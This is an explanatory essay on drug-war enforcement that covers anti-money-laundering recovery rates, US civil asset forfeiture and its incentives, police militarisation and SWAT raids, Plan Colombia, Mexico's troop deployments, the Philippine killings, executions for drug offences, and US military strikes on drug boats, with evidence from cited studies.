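The usual estimates of how much criminal money the controls stop are tiny. The United Nations put the figure at 0.2% in 2011, according to interest.co.nz, and Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, put it at about 0.1%. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol calculates that authorities worldwide recover some $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

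Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so the $3 trillion figure is little better than a guess, and Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and the findings not definitive. But even if the true total were a tenth as large, the authorities would still be recovering only 1% of it.

A more serious objection is that the amount recovered may be the wrong measure. The controls could also make crime less profitable, or help convict people whose money the state never finds, and the ratio captures neither effect. Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of the 1990 cocaine price gives a rough check on the effect on profits. They estimated that laundering made up 2–4% of what users paid, which suggests the controls raised the trade's costs only slightly, though the figure is old and covers a single drug. Judge and Kashyap think the system is clearly better than having no rules but falls far short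 of what is possible. They also count some harms that Pol's sum leaves out, including lost privacy and people who cannot get bank accounts.

FinCEN does much better when someone is tricked into wiring money to a fraudster. The victim or the bank can alert its rapid response programme, which asks foreign governments to freeze the funds. In the 2025 fiscal year, the programme received reports of $362.6 million in stolen money, and its partners froze half of it. That rate covers only cases that somebody reported, often quickly, so it can't be applied to fraud in general. But it is hundreds of times the estimated rate for criminal money as a whole, and the obvious difference is that the victim or bank told the authorities where to look.

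## Seizing property without a conviction

When American police find suspected drug money, the government can keep it through criminal or civil forfeiture. In criminal forfeiture, a court convicts the owner and takes the property as part of the sentence. In civil forfeiture, the government brings a case against the property itself and does not have to convict or even charge anyone. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017) traces the practice to English shipping laws, under which the Crown sued ships because their owners were often abroad or hard to find. That reason doesn't usually apply to cash found in a car, because the owner is usually present.

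### One seizure in Nevada

On 23 January 2013, a state trooper stopped Straughn Gorman's motor home near Elko, Nevada, for driving slowly in the left lane. According to *United States of America v. $167,070.00 in United States Currency* (2015), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, the trooper came to suspect that Gorman was carrying drug money. No drug-sniffing dog was available and Gorman refused a search, so the trooper let him go without a ticket after about twenty minutes.

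The trooper phoned a sheriff's deputy who had a dog. The deputy waited further along the road, saw the motor home drift onto the edge line, and stopped it at about 10:15. When he proposed a dog sniff, Gorman answered, "I have objection, if that means anything." The dog alerted, the deputy obtained a warrant, and the search turned up $167,070. There were no drugs, and nobody charged Gorman with a crime or a traffic offence, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Feds will fight to keep $167,000 taken from driver in Northern Nevada*.

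Federal prosecutors filed their case against the money on 17 June, almost five months later. The following February they asked for judgment without a trial, in papers that left out the first stop. Gorman's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the evidence, and in June 2015 he did, relying on the Supreme Court's new decision in *Rodriguez*. He ordered the government to return the money within 30 days and entered final judgment in July, nearly two and a half years after the seizure. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *United States v. Gorman* (2017).

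Gorman had paid his lawyers a $25,000 retainer and owed them an hourly fee once it ran out. The judge ordered the government to pay $146,938.50 towards the bill, equal to about 88% of the money in dispute. The judge never decided whether that money was linked to drug crime, and the deputy's search had also found evidence consistent with drug trafficking. Gorman won because of how the police had searched, and because he had enough money at stake to justify hiring three lawyers.

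### Who must prove what, and who pays

| | Criminal forfeiture | Federal civil forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| The case is against | a person | the property |
| The government must prove | guilt beyond reasonable doubt, then that the property is more likely than not linked to the crime | that the property is more likely than not linked to a crime |
| The owner must prove | nothing, as the defendant | innocence, if someone else committed the crime |
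| If the owner does nothing | prosecutors must still prove guilt | the agency usually keeps the property without a hearing |
| The owner's lawyer | free if the defendant is poor | mostly at the owner's expense, with repayment after a win |

The U.S. Code's *General rules for civil forfeiture proceedings* (2022) sets the deadlines. A federal agency must notify the owner within 60 days of a seizure, or 90 if local police seized the property and handed it over. The owner then has at least 35 days after the agency mails the notice to file a claim. If no claim arrives, the agency declares the property forfeited without a judge reviewing the case. Agencies can do this with any amount of cash, but not with houses or land. If the owner files a claim, prosecutors have 90 days to go to court or return the property, unless a judge grants more time.

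In Massachusetts the government needs only probable cause to take property, while some other states require "clear and convincing" evidence or even proof beyond reasonable doubt, as Naples-Mitchell (2026) explains in *District attorneys can take control of people's property*. In June 2026 Colorado became the second state to give owners a right to a lawyer, according to Reason's *Colorado becomes second state to create right to an attorney* (2026).

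Most cases are much smaller than Gorman's. The best figures come from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian-leaning law firm that litigates against civil forfeiture. The fourth edition of its *Policing for Profit* (March 2026) puts the median cash forfeiture in 24 states at $1,678 and the legal cost of a simple case at about $3,300. For the typical owner, then, hiring a lawyer costs more than the seized cash is worth. Judges decided only 4% of a large sample of Indiana cases. More than 86% of owners who contested a seizure there settled, usually for at least half of the property.

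These figures do not show how many owners were innocent, because a dealer may also prefer losing $1,700 to explaining in court where it came from. But the procedure does little to separate innocent owners from dealers, since both have good reason not to contest the seizure.

### Who keeps the money

The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 gave federal agencies a direct stake in forfeiture by letting the Justice Department keep forfeited money in a fund and spend it on law enforcement. The department could also share proceeds with local police who had helped. Local agencies could receive up to 90% at first and 80% from about 1989. They could also seize property on their own and ask a federal agency to "adopt" the seizure, that is, process it under federal law and send back their share.

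Adoption let police get around their own legislatures. Kantor and colleagues found that before 1984, local police in the median state kept none of what they seized. California, Illinois and New York were among the states that gave them nothing. Federal forfeitures rose from $27 million in 1984 to $556 million in 1993. Attorney General Richard Thornburgh spoke with satisfaction of agents in forfeited cars arresting dealers who then served time in a "forfeiture-financed prison."

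Some agencies now share the financial incentive for forfeiture with contractors. *Miami sheriff hired a private law firm* (Reason, November 2026) reported that the firm profits from the forfeiture cases it pursues.

The 1988 United Nations trafficking convention then spread confiscation to nearly every country. Article 5 requires each party to allow confiscation of drug proceeds or property of equal value. Traffickers cannot escape this by converting the proceeds or mixing them with lawful money. As far as its legal principles allow, each party may also consider reversing the burden of proof, so that the owner would have to show that suspected proceeds had a lawful origin. During the drafting, one delegate wanted to limit this reversal to convicted traffickers, and several others thought their legal systems could not accept it at all, which may be why it is optional.

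The treaty does not require states to confiscate property without a conviction, and it lets them decide what to do with the proceeds. Four years before the treaty, the US Congress chose to pay proceeds to the agency that made the seizure.

### Whether the money changes what police do

Kantor and colleagues measured the effect of the 1984 act by comparing two groups of states before and after it passed. In the first group, which included Texas and Florida, police had already kept most of what they seized, so federal sharing changed little. It changed much more in the second group, where police had kept nothing. They estimated that the act raised drug arrests by about 37%. Arrest rates for other crimes did not change, but road deaths rose, apparently because police spent less time on traffic enforcement. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, which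 is questionable for the years when crack was spreading, since it reached cities at different times.

Baicker and Jacobson (2007), in *Finders keepers*, found similar behaviour with a different method, combining records of police seizures with data on local budgets. County governments took back a significant part of the seized money by cutting their own funding for the police. The incentive is therefore weaker than the statutes suggest, but police still seized more where they could keep the assets in practice.

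In *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit in the United States*, Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams (2011) examined whether police use the federal programme to avoid strict state laws. They matched a national survey of police agencies with federal payment records and found that agencies received more federal money where state law made forfeiture harder or less profitable.

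Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019) found in *To Serve and Collect* that where officials could easily keep forfeiture revenue, local government deficits led to more property seizures and more arrests of black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution. Arrests of white people rose for prostitution but not for drugs or drunk driving. Higher crime in towns with financial trouble would not explain why the increase depended on whether officials could easily keep the revenue.

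In Tennessee, drugs mostly travel east on Interstate 40 and the cash comes back west. Drug task forces there made ten times as many stops in the westbound lanes, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Police in Many States Can Seize Your Property*. This suggests that their main aim was to seize cash rather than to keep drugs off the street.

### How much governments take

The Institute for Justice's *How Much Is Forfeited?* counts at least $82 billion in forfeitures since 2000, of which $57 billion was federal. The Institute is a campaigning law firm with reason to favour large numbers, but its federal total averages about $2.4 billion a year, which is no higher than official figures. The Justice Department's Inspector General counted $28 billion over ten years, or $2.8 billion a year, according to The Patriot Post's *Billions in Civil Asset Plunder*. The state figures are less certain because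 more than a third of the yearly data are missing.

These totals are a poor measure of roadside seizures because they include criminal forfeitures and large fraud cases. Two cases accounted for $1.87 billion of the $4.5 billion that the federal government took in 2023. The DEA's cash seizures are a better measure. They came to more than $4 billion over a decade, and according to Reason's *DHS Continues Airport Cash Seizures* (2025), which cites a 2017 Inspector General's report, $3.2 billion of that was never connected to criminal charges.

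In 34 states with usable records, forfeiture revenue stayed between about $300 million and $350 million a year from 2014 to 2023. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by roughly a fifth.

### The case for forfeiture

Defenders of forfeiture argue that imprisoning traffickers achieves little if their organisation keeps its capital. Stefan Cassella, a former Justice Department forfeiture official, told Congress that forfeiture was "one of the most powerful and important tools" that federal agencies had. Civil cases also allow the government to take the property of people who cannot be convicted because they have died or fled.

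The government can also use forfeited money to repay victims. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed, a civil forfeiture against the estate of a dead investor raised $2.2 billion for people who had lost their savings. This is a strong argument for civil forfeiture in fraud cases, but a much weaker one in drug cases, because a drug sale seldom leaves an identifiable victim to repay.

The argument about capital fits some drug seizures, such as the $800,000 that federal agents took from two suitcases at a Dallas airport in January 2025, but not the median case of $1,678. Even large losses may not stop a dealer. Reason describes a man whose cash agents seized three times and who was still in business when police searched his house and found seven pounds of marijuana. Seizures do cost the trade money, but users bore that cost in Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of the cocaine price.

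The best evidence that forfeiture reduces crime also comes from Kantor and colleagues. They estimated that crime fell by about 17% in the states where the 1984 act let police keep more of what they seized, mainly because thefts and burglaries fell. That is a very large effect for a programme that supplied a small fraction of police spending. It might be real if thieves feared losing their property or had been stealing to buy drugs, but crime could also have been following different trends in those states.

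Later evidence points the other way. The Institute for Justice's *Does Forfeiture Work* (2021) compared forfeiture with local crime, drug use and economic data in Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota. More forfeiture revenue did not help police solve more crimes or reduce drug use, and police forfeited more when the local economy was weak.

New Mexico provides a more direct test, because it abolished civil forfeiture in 2015 and sent the proceeds of criminal forfeiture to the state's general fund. Crime there did not rise compared with neighbouring states, according to the Institute for Justice's *New Report Finds Civil Forfeiture Rakes in Billions Each Year* (2020). Both studies come from an opponent of forfeiture, and a small effect could easily go unnoticed in a single state, though an effect as large as 17% would be harder to miss.

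### Limits since 2000

Until 2000 the U.S. federal government needed only probable cause to forfeit property, and the owner then had to prove that the property was not connected to a crime. Owners also had to post a bond before they could contest many seizures. The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act, which Congress passed that year, moved the burden of proof to the government, abolished the bond and set the present deadlines. It also required the government to pay the legal fees of owners who substantially win, but it still let agencies keep the proceeds.

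Attorney General Eric Holder banned most adoptions of local seizures in January 2015. Attorney General Jeff Sessions allowed them again in July 2017. Sessions did not need a vote in Congress because Holder had imposed the ban by internal order.

The Supreme Court has done more to limit the size of forfeitures than to restrict the procedure. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the state had tried to take Tyson Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover after he sold a small amount of heroin, an offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Court held unanimously that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines applies to the states. It did not define "excessive", and Timbs had to keep litigating in Indiana until 2021.

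*Culley v. Marshall* (2024) concerned two Alabama women whose cars police had seized over drugs that other people were carrying. Both recovered their cars after more than a year. They argued that owners should get an early hearing on whether police may hold a car while the case continues. The Court ruled against them, six to three, and held that a timely final hearing is enough. *Your car can be guilty, even when you're not* (Rogers, 2026) cites a study of Alabama cases in which about a quarter of owners never faced a related charge.

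The Court has long defended civil forfeiture on the ground that the first Congress used it against ships. Legal Theory Blog's *Dawson on Forgotten Forfeiture* (2026) summarises an article by Match Dawson, a law professor who thinks this history is incomplete. Under a 1790 law, owners who had neither been wilfully negligent nor meant to defraud could ask the Treasury secretary for their property back, and the secretaries granted relief in more than 90% of cases.

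Pressure from outside the courts ended the DEA's airport searches, at least for a time. In July 2024 the Institute for Justice released a passenger's video of a search. That November the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Drug Enforcement Administration's Transportation Interdiction Activities* (2024) revealed that one DEA office had been paying an airline employee a percentage of the forfeited cash. The employee sent agents the names of passengers who had bought tickets within 48 hours of flying. None of the five passengers on one morning's list had a relevant criminal record. An officer held one traveller's bag until the traveller agreed to a search. The search found nothing, and the traveller missed the flight. The office kept records only when it seized something, so nobody can calculate how often its searches found nothing.

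The Justice Department suspended most such searches on 12 November 2024, and the DEA's head ended the programme in January 2025. An internal review had found that agents seized $22 million between 2022 and 2024 but arrested only 57 people. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz wanted the searches reinstated and credited the programme with seizing 33 kilograms of fentanyl, among other drugs, over the same period (*Blackburn, Cruz Urge DOJ to Reinstate Drug Searches at Airports*, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, 2025).

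Other agencies kept using the same tactics. Homeland Security task forces searched passengers and seized cash at two Dallas airports throughout 2025. The Capitol Forum's *DEA Pushing to Restart Program That Allegedly Seized Millions* (January 2026) reported that the DEA was trying to revive its own programme.

A permanent change would need a statute. The main proposal is the Fifth Amendment Integrity Restoration (FAIR) Act. It would require clear and convincing evidence and make the government prove that the owner took part in the crime, knowingly allowed it or deliberately ignored it, according to *Forfeiture Reform*, a summary by the defence lawyers' association NACDL. A 2023 version, which would also have ended federal sharing and agencies' profit from forfeiture, passed the House Judiciary Committee 26–0 but never became law. Tim Walberg, a Republican, and Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, introduced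 a new House bill on 20 February 2026. By June it had only been referred to committees, according to Congress Docket's *FAIR Act of 2026* (2026).

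## Military methods in policing and interdiction

Governments have enforced the drug ban partly by military methods, because some traffickers carry weapons and many work at sea or in areas that police do not control. Militarisation means that police adopt such methods, or that armed forces take over police work. In *Militarization and Policing*, Kraska (2007) treats militarisation as a matter of degree, since all police may use force, and judges how militarised a police force is by its equipment, culture, organisation and operations. A comparison that includes armies and navies must also consider what law they act under and when they may kill.

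| | American police drug raid | Mexican army deployment | American attack on a boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | assault rifles, stun grenades, sometimes armoured vehicles | army weapons | drones, aircraft and missiles |
| Organisation | police squad modelled on special forces | soldiers, often alongside police | armed forces alone |
| Legal authority | usually a judge's search warrant | the president's orders, later the constitution | the president's claim of an armed conflict |
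| Deadly force | against an immediate threat | in principle, against an immediate threat | against any boat that commanders identify as a target |

### Soldiers and surplus at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the American army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. In 1981 Congress loosened this limit because federal and local police could not cope with the volume of drugs entering the country, according to *Posse Comitatus Revisited*.

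The armed forces were already giving police information, equipment and training. In a 1981 report, the House of Representatives complained that some commanders refused lawful requests for help because the old act was ambiguous. The new law specified what help the military could give, and it let military personnel operate equipment lent to drug agencies. The Defense Department then adopted a policy of cooperating as far as national security and readiness allowed, according to GAO's *Military Cooperation With Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (1983), testimony by congressional auditors. Soldiers still could not normally search or arrest people.

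Compliance with that remaining limit is mostly a matter of military self-restraint, because courts rarely exclude evidence or dismiss charges over a violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018). The Pentagon once showed such restraint after a death. In May 1997 a Marine on a drug surveillance patrol in Texas shot dead Esequiel Hernández, an 18-year-old herding goats near the Mexican border, and within months the Pentagon suspended armed ground patrols of that kind.

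Around 1990 the Defense Department also began giving police surplus equipment for drug enforcement. Congress later opened the scheme, now called the 1033 Program, to police work in general. The equipment includes assault rifles, computers and socks, and police departments pay only for shipping. One official who ran the programme locally called it "Uncle Sam's Goodwill Store", according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* (2020). *War Comes Home* (2014), a report by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes militarised policing, estimates that about 500 agencies have received vehicles built to survive roadside bombs.

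US presidents have repeatedly changed the rules for transferring military equipment to police. Barack Obama restricted these transfers in 2015, after armoured police confronted protesters in Ferguson, Missouri. Donald Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017, Joe Biden brought many of them back in 2022, and Trump ordered more transfers in 2025.

### Drug raids

American police formed most of their early special weapons and tactics (SWAT) teams in the late 1960s and 1970s to deal with riots, snipers and hostage-takers. These squads carry heavy weapons and train like military special forces. Kraska and Kappeler (1997), in *Militarizing American Police*, surveyed 690 agencies that each served at least 50,000 people, and 548 replied. The share with such a unit rose from 59% in 1982 to 89% in 1995.

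In the 193 departments with complete records, the teams' average deployments also rose, from 13 a year in 1980 to 83 in 1995. About three quarters of all deployments in 1995 were to serve warrants, mostly in drug raids, and only 3.6% were for hostage situations. Commanders said the drug war of the late 1980s had produced more search warrants than police had ever had to serve. Several added that forfeited assets sometimes paid for the teams' new equipment.

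Kraska later estimated that SWAT deployments grew from about 3,000 a year in the early 1980s to about 45,000 by 2000, and that more than 80% were drug raids. These totals come from police departments' survey responses, since nobody keeps a national count.

Drug offences suit this method for two reasons. Nobody reports the sale, so police often search a house to find out whether there is a crime to prosecute. The evidence is also small enough to flush down a toilet, which gives police a reason to break in without warning. Kraska called the raids a crude form of drug investigation and had recorded more than 275 that went seriously wrong. One captain told Kraska and Kappeler about a shoot-out during a crack raid in which bullets passed through a wall and riddled a baby's crib in the next apartment. The family was out, but the captain's department cut back on raids afterwards.

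The ACLU obtained reports on 818 SWAT deployments by 20 agencies in 2011 and 2012. Police were searching for drugs in 62% of them, and only 7% involved a hostage, a barricaded suspect or an active shooter. Officers found a weapon in 35% of the cases where they expected one. The sample was not random, because it depended on which agencies answered the ACLU's requests. Many records were also incomplete.

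Maryland's data are much better, because a state law made every agency report every SWAT deployment between 2010 and 2014. Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, analysed all of the roughly 8,200 deployments. Of these, 91% were to serve search warrants and 5% were for barricaded suspects. Police forced their way in about two thirds of the time but fired shots in only 1.2% of deployments, and someone died in about nine deployments. Teams also went more often to areas with more black residents, even after Mummolo accounted for local crime and income.

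Mummolo then tested whether the teams made anyone safer, using data on about 9,000 agencies nationwide in 2000, 2004 and 2008. About 29% of them gained or lost a SWAT team in that time, which made it possible to compare the same agency with and without one. Violent crime rose by 6.5% after an agency acquired a team. When Mummolo allowed for each agency's existing trend, the estimate fell to 4.3% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Mummolo found no sign that teams reduced crime or protected officers. Agencies do not acquire SWAT teams at random, so this does not prove that the teams are useless, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in the data.

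The reason for the increase in raids is less certain. Critics often blame federal grants, which rewarded drug enforcement. Koslicki (2017), in *SWAT mobilization trends*, found instead that departments created fewer SWAT teams and used them less for drug warrants after this funding peaked in 1990. Koslicki admitted that something else may have changed in the same year. It is also unclear whether raids have declined along with drug arrests since 2006, because Maryland let its reporting law expire.

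### Why the evidence for military equipment collapsed

In 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions cited research when he announced that police could again receive the restricted equipment. Two papers published that year in the same economics journal had found that surplus military gear reduced crime, and one had also found that it reduced assaults on officers. Sessions summarized the research accurately, but the papers' data were not good enough to support these findings.

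One problem was that the papers used county totals, although the equipment goes to individual police departments. Suppose a county contains a city with 1,000 crimes a year and a suburb with 100, and only the suburb's police receive rifles. Over the next year, crime in the city falls to 900 for unrelated reasons, while crime in the suburb stays the same. The county total falls by 9%, so the rifles appear to have reduced crime even though it didn't change in the suburb that received them.

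Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, reproduced the original results with the original data. They then repeated the analysis with newer records for each police department, which existed because Obama's rules had required regular inventories, and no longer found a fall in crime.

The earlier researchers also lacked a full history of each department's equipment. They had a list of what police held in 2014 and when it had been shipped, and they treated this as a record of what each department had owned in every previous year. But departments return, swap and destroy equipment. The political scientist Kenneth Lowande traced individual items through 3.8 million inventory records and found that about one weapon in five left its department within five years. Mummolo explains in *Re-evaluating police militarization*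 that these losses were associated with policing outcomes, so leaving them out could bias the results.

Lowande studied Obama's 2015 recall of military equipment, which made several hundred police departments give up certain weapons and vehicles while others kept similar equipment for arbitrary reasons. The University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020) reports that violent crime and officer safety changed by about the same amount in both groups. The recall covered only some kinds of equipment, so it cannot show what would happen if police lost all their military equipment.

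The poor records also weaken the popular argument that the programme leads police to kill more civilians. Route Fifty's *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (2020) describes research in four states, where the best-equipped agencies killed civilians at more than twice the rate of the least-equipped. Lowande thinks such studies have the same flaws as those Sessions cited. The evidence that SWAT teams bring no measurable benefit is stronger than any evidence about the effects of the surplus equipment.

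### Plan Colombia

The United States has fought the drug trade abroad mostly by paying and training other countries' forces. The largest such programme was Plan Colombia, for which Congress approved a first big package of $1.3 billion in 2000. Colombia was then fighting the FARC, a guerrilla army that financed itself partly by taxing coca, and right-wing paramilitaries who were also funded by the drug trade. Over the next fifteen years American aid totalled roughly $10 billion, most of it for the army and police. The money paid for helicopters, intelligence, training, and planes that sprayed coca fields with weedkiller.

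Congress at first allowed Colombia to use the military aid only for drug operations. In 2002, with the war on terrorism under way, it let Colombia use the same helicopters and battalions directly against the guerrillas.

The effect on coca did not last. UN surveys recorded about 163,000 hectares of coca in Colombia in 2000, 48,000 in 2013 and a record 253,000 in 2023. Spraying was an especially inefficient way to reduce the crop. The economists Daniel Mejía, Pascual Restrepo and Sandra Rozo compared land just inside and just outside a strip along the Ecuadorian border where Colombia had stopped spraying after Ecuador objected. They estimated that spraying a hectare reduced coca by 0.02 to 0.03 hectares, so police had to spray more than thirty hectares to eliminate one. Colombia stopped aerial spraying in 2015 over fears that the chemical caused cancer.

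Colombia's security improved much more. Murders fell by more than half between 2002 and 2015, and kidnappings fell from over 3,000 a year to about 200. The FARC lost perhaps half its fighters and signed a peace agreement in 2016. American helicopters and intelligence helped, but Colombia also raised taxes to pay for a bigger army, and most paramilitaries disbanded after negotiations.

Colombia's special peace court found that soldiers killed at least 6,402 civilians between 2002 and 2008 and presented them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Commanders had created an incentive for these killings by judging units on the number of enemies they killed and rewarding soldiers with leave and promotion. Judging police by arrests can similarly push them towards easy targets, though with far milder results.

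Military force was much more effective against the FARC than against the cocaine trade, because the FARC had leaders, camps and territory, and could not easily replace experienced commanders. Coca farmers and smugglers were easy to replace as long as people wanted to buy cocaine.

### Mexico's troops

In December 2006, days after taking office, Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, sent about 6,500 soldiers and police against traffickers in the state of Michoacán. The campaign later grew to tens of thousands of troops across the country, and the government focused on capturing or killing cartel leaders. Murders in Mexico rose from about 8,900 in 2007 to 27,200 in 2011. After a dip, they passed 30,000 in 2017 and stayed above that level for years.

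The timing suggests that the campaign caused the violence, but Calderón might have sent troops to places that were about to become more violent anyway. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), by the economist Melissa Dell, addresses this problem by studying close elections for mayor. Mayors run the local police, and those from Calderón's party, the PAN, were more likely to help his campaign. Towns that vote heavily for the PAN may differ from others in many ways, but a town where it wins 50.5% of the two-party vote should closely resemble one where it wins 49.5%, except that only the first gets a PAN mayor. If drug killings then differ between such towns, the election result is the likely cause.

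In an average month, about 6% of the Mexican towns in Dell's sample had a drug-related killing. The monthly chance of one was about 8 percentage points higher after the National Action Party (PAN) narrowly won a mayoral election than after it narrowly lost. Most of those killed were involved in the drug trade. Dell concluded that crackdowns weakened whichever group controlled a town, and that its rivals then fought to take over.

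Dell also tested for displacement, using a model of the road network in which traffickers take the cheapest route to the American border and a PAN victory raises the cost of crossing a town. In towns where the model predicted a new route, but whose own mayors had not changed, the value of drugs seized rose by nearly a fifth, and the monthly chance of a drug killing rose from about 4.4% to 5.8%.

The design gives convincing evidence about towns with close elections in the early years of the campaign. It does not measure how much of the national rise in murders the army caused, since cartels were also splitting and rearming for other reasons.

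Interdiction in one country can also cause violence in another. In *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020), Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo studied what happened in Mexico when Colombia began seizing much more cocaine. Because demand for cocaine is inelastic, a shortage increases the trade's total revenue. This gives Mexican cartels, which cannot settle disputes in court, more reason to fight. The economists compared month-to-month changes in Colombian seizures with killings in Mexico, reasoning that events in Mexican towns do not determine when Colombian police find a shipment.

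Violence in Mexico rose when Colombia seized more drugs. The effect was largest near the American border and where several cartels competed. By one estimate, the fall in Colombian supply could account for 10% to 14% of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009. Most of the increase had other causes, but this is still a large side effect of a policy that Colombian officials counted as a success.

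Mexico's emergency deployment of soldiers has become a permanent military police force. Before he became president in 2018, Andrés Manuel López Obrador promised to send the soldiers back to barracks. He then created a National Guard that was nominally civilian but staffed largely by soldiers. In 2023 the Supreme Court blocked a law that gave the army control of the Guard, so in 2024 his party amended the constitution to give the army that control.

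### The Philippine killings

Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines in June 2016 after promising to kill drug dealers. Police visited people on local lists of suspected users and sellers, and shot thousands. They usually reported that the suspect had fought back, which made the killing self-defence in law. Unidentified gunmen killed many more. Philippine agencies acknowledged 6,252 deaths (Reuters, *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC*, 2026), while human rights groups put the total as high as 30,000 (Inquisitr, *Rodrigo Duterte, 81, goes on trial at International Criminal Court*, 2026). Much of the gap comes from killings by gunmen, which the official figure leaves out.

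Ordinary police officers did much of the killing with pistols, after their president had publicly encouraged them. The violence required no army or new weapons. A police force can therefore become extremely violent without scoring high on measures of militarisation such as armoured vehicles or special units.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity. Duterte took the Philippines out of the court in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before then. After his family fell out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague.

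Duterte's trial at the International Criminal Court opened on 30 November 2026. *Duterte at the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes it as the highest-level trial at the court. He pleaded not guilty to three counts, which cover killings while he was mayor of Davao City and while he was president, and could face life in prison. Prosecutors accuse him of creating, funding and arming death squads. The deputy prosecutor told the judges that Duterte had been "clear and unapologetic" about his aim of neutralising alleged criminals, including by murder (Gavilan, 2026, *ICC deputy prosecutor*). His lawyers reply that there was no nationwide policy, that he is not responsible for murders by police and armed groups, and that the killings do not meet the threshold for crimes against humanity.

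The charges against Duterte name fewer than a hundred victims because prosecutors must prove each killing. The case might never have reached court if Duterte and Marcos had remained allies, so it is weak evidence that international law can restrain a government while the killing continues.

### Executions

A few governments kill drug offenders after a trial. Girelli, Jofré and Larasati (2026), in *The Death Penalty for Drug Offences*, a yearly count by Harm Reduction International, which opposes the death penalty, give these minimum worldwide figures:

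| Year | Known drug executions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 369 |
| 2017 | 289 |
| 2018 | 98 |
| 2019 | 116 |
| 2020 | 30 |
| 2021 | 131 |
| 2022 | 324 |
| 2023 | 467 |
| 2024 | 615 |
| 2025 | 1,212 |

The totals leave out China, Vietnam and North Korea, which keep their figures secret, so the true numbers are higher. Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 1,257, or 46% of all known executions that year. Iran carried out most of them.

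| Country | 2024 | 2025 | Drug cases as a share of the country's 2025 executions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | at least 485 | at least 955 | 46 |
| Saudi Arabia | 122 | 240 | 67 |
| Singapore | 8 | 15 | 88 |
| Kuwait | 0 | 2 | 12 |

Known executions for drug offences have fallen as well as risen over the years. In late 2017 Iran raised the minimum quantities of drugs that carry a death sentence, and known drug executions worldwide fell by two thirds the following year. They began to rise again in 2021. Iran's executions for all crimes rose at the same time, alongside protests and growing repression, which suggests that the government was using the death penalty to intimidate the public as well as to fight drugs. About a third of the people Iran executed for drug offences in 2025 came from ethnic minorities.

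Algeria and the Maldives introduced the death penalty for some drug offences in 2025, bringing the number of countries that allow it for such offences to 36. In June 2026, Jordan's prime minister announced plans to do the same. The UN drug treaties neither require nor prohibit executions.

Singapore defends its executions as a deterrent. Its government points out that after it made the death penalty mandatory in 1990 for trafficking more than 1,200 grams of opium, the average amount that traffickers carried fell by about two thirds. The drop is good evidence that traffickers know the threshold, but they could carry less each time and make more trips. Girelli and colleagues see little evidence that executions reduce drug use or drug crime, and note that many of those executed held low-level jobs that others could easily fill.

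### Attacks on boats

For decades the US Coast Guard dealt with smugglers at sea by arresting them. A marksman in a helicopter could disable a speedboat's engines, a crew would board the boat, and prosecutors would try the smugglers in an American court. The method was still working in 2025, when the Coast Guard reported record cocaine seizures.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to start designating cartels as terrorist organisations. The State Department listed eight groups the next month, including the Sinaloa cartel and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. A designation freezes a group's assets and makes supporting it a crime, but it does not authorise military force.

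On 2 September 2025 the American military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people. Two of them had survived the first strike and were holding on to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The campaign later spread to the eastern Pacific. It had killed 205 people by the end of May 2026 (ABC News, *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 3*, 2026), and the total had reached at least 249 people and 81 vessels by 1 December (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, 2026). Deaths fell from about 23 a month through May to about seven a month afterwards.

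The government defends the strikes under both the laws of war and the American Constitution. In October 2025 it notified Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels, and it described the people on the boats as unlawful combatants. It argues that drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, that this amounts to an attack, and that drug cargoes are legitimate targets because they pay for the cartels' weapons. It also argues that the president can order the strikes as commander-in-chief. A 1973 law normally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Justice Department argued that the strikes were not hostilities, because American forces fired from too far away for the crews to endanger them.

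Critics reply that this last argument undermines the claim of an armed conflict. Under international law, an armed conflict with a private group requires sustained fighting against an organised force, and selling drugs does not count as fighting. Without such a conflict, the people on the boats are criminal suspects, and the state may kill them only to stop an immediate threat to life. UN human rights experts took this view two weeks after the first attack and called the attack a violation of the right to life. Turse (2025), in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People*, counts the dead as civilians. Even in an armed conflict, the laws of war forbid attacks on shipwrecked survivors who are no longer fighting.

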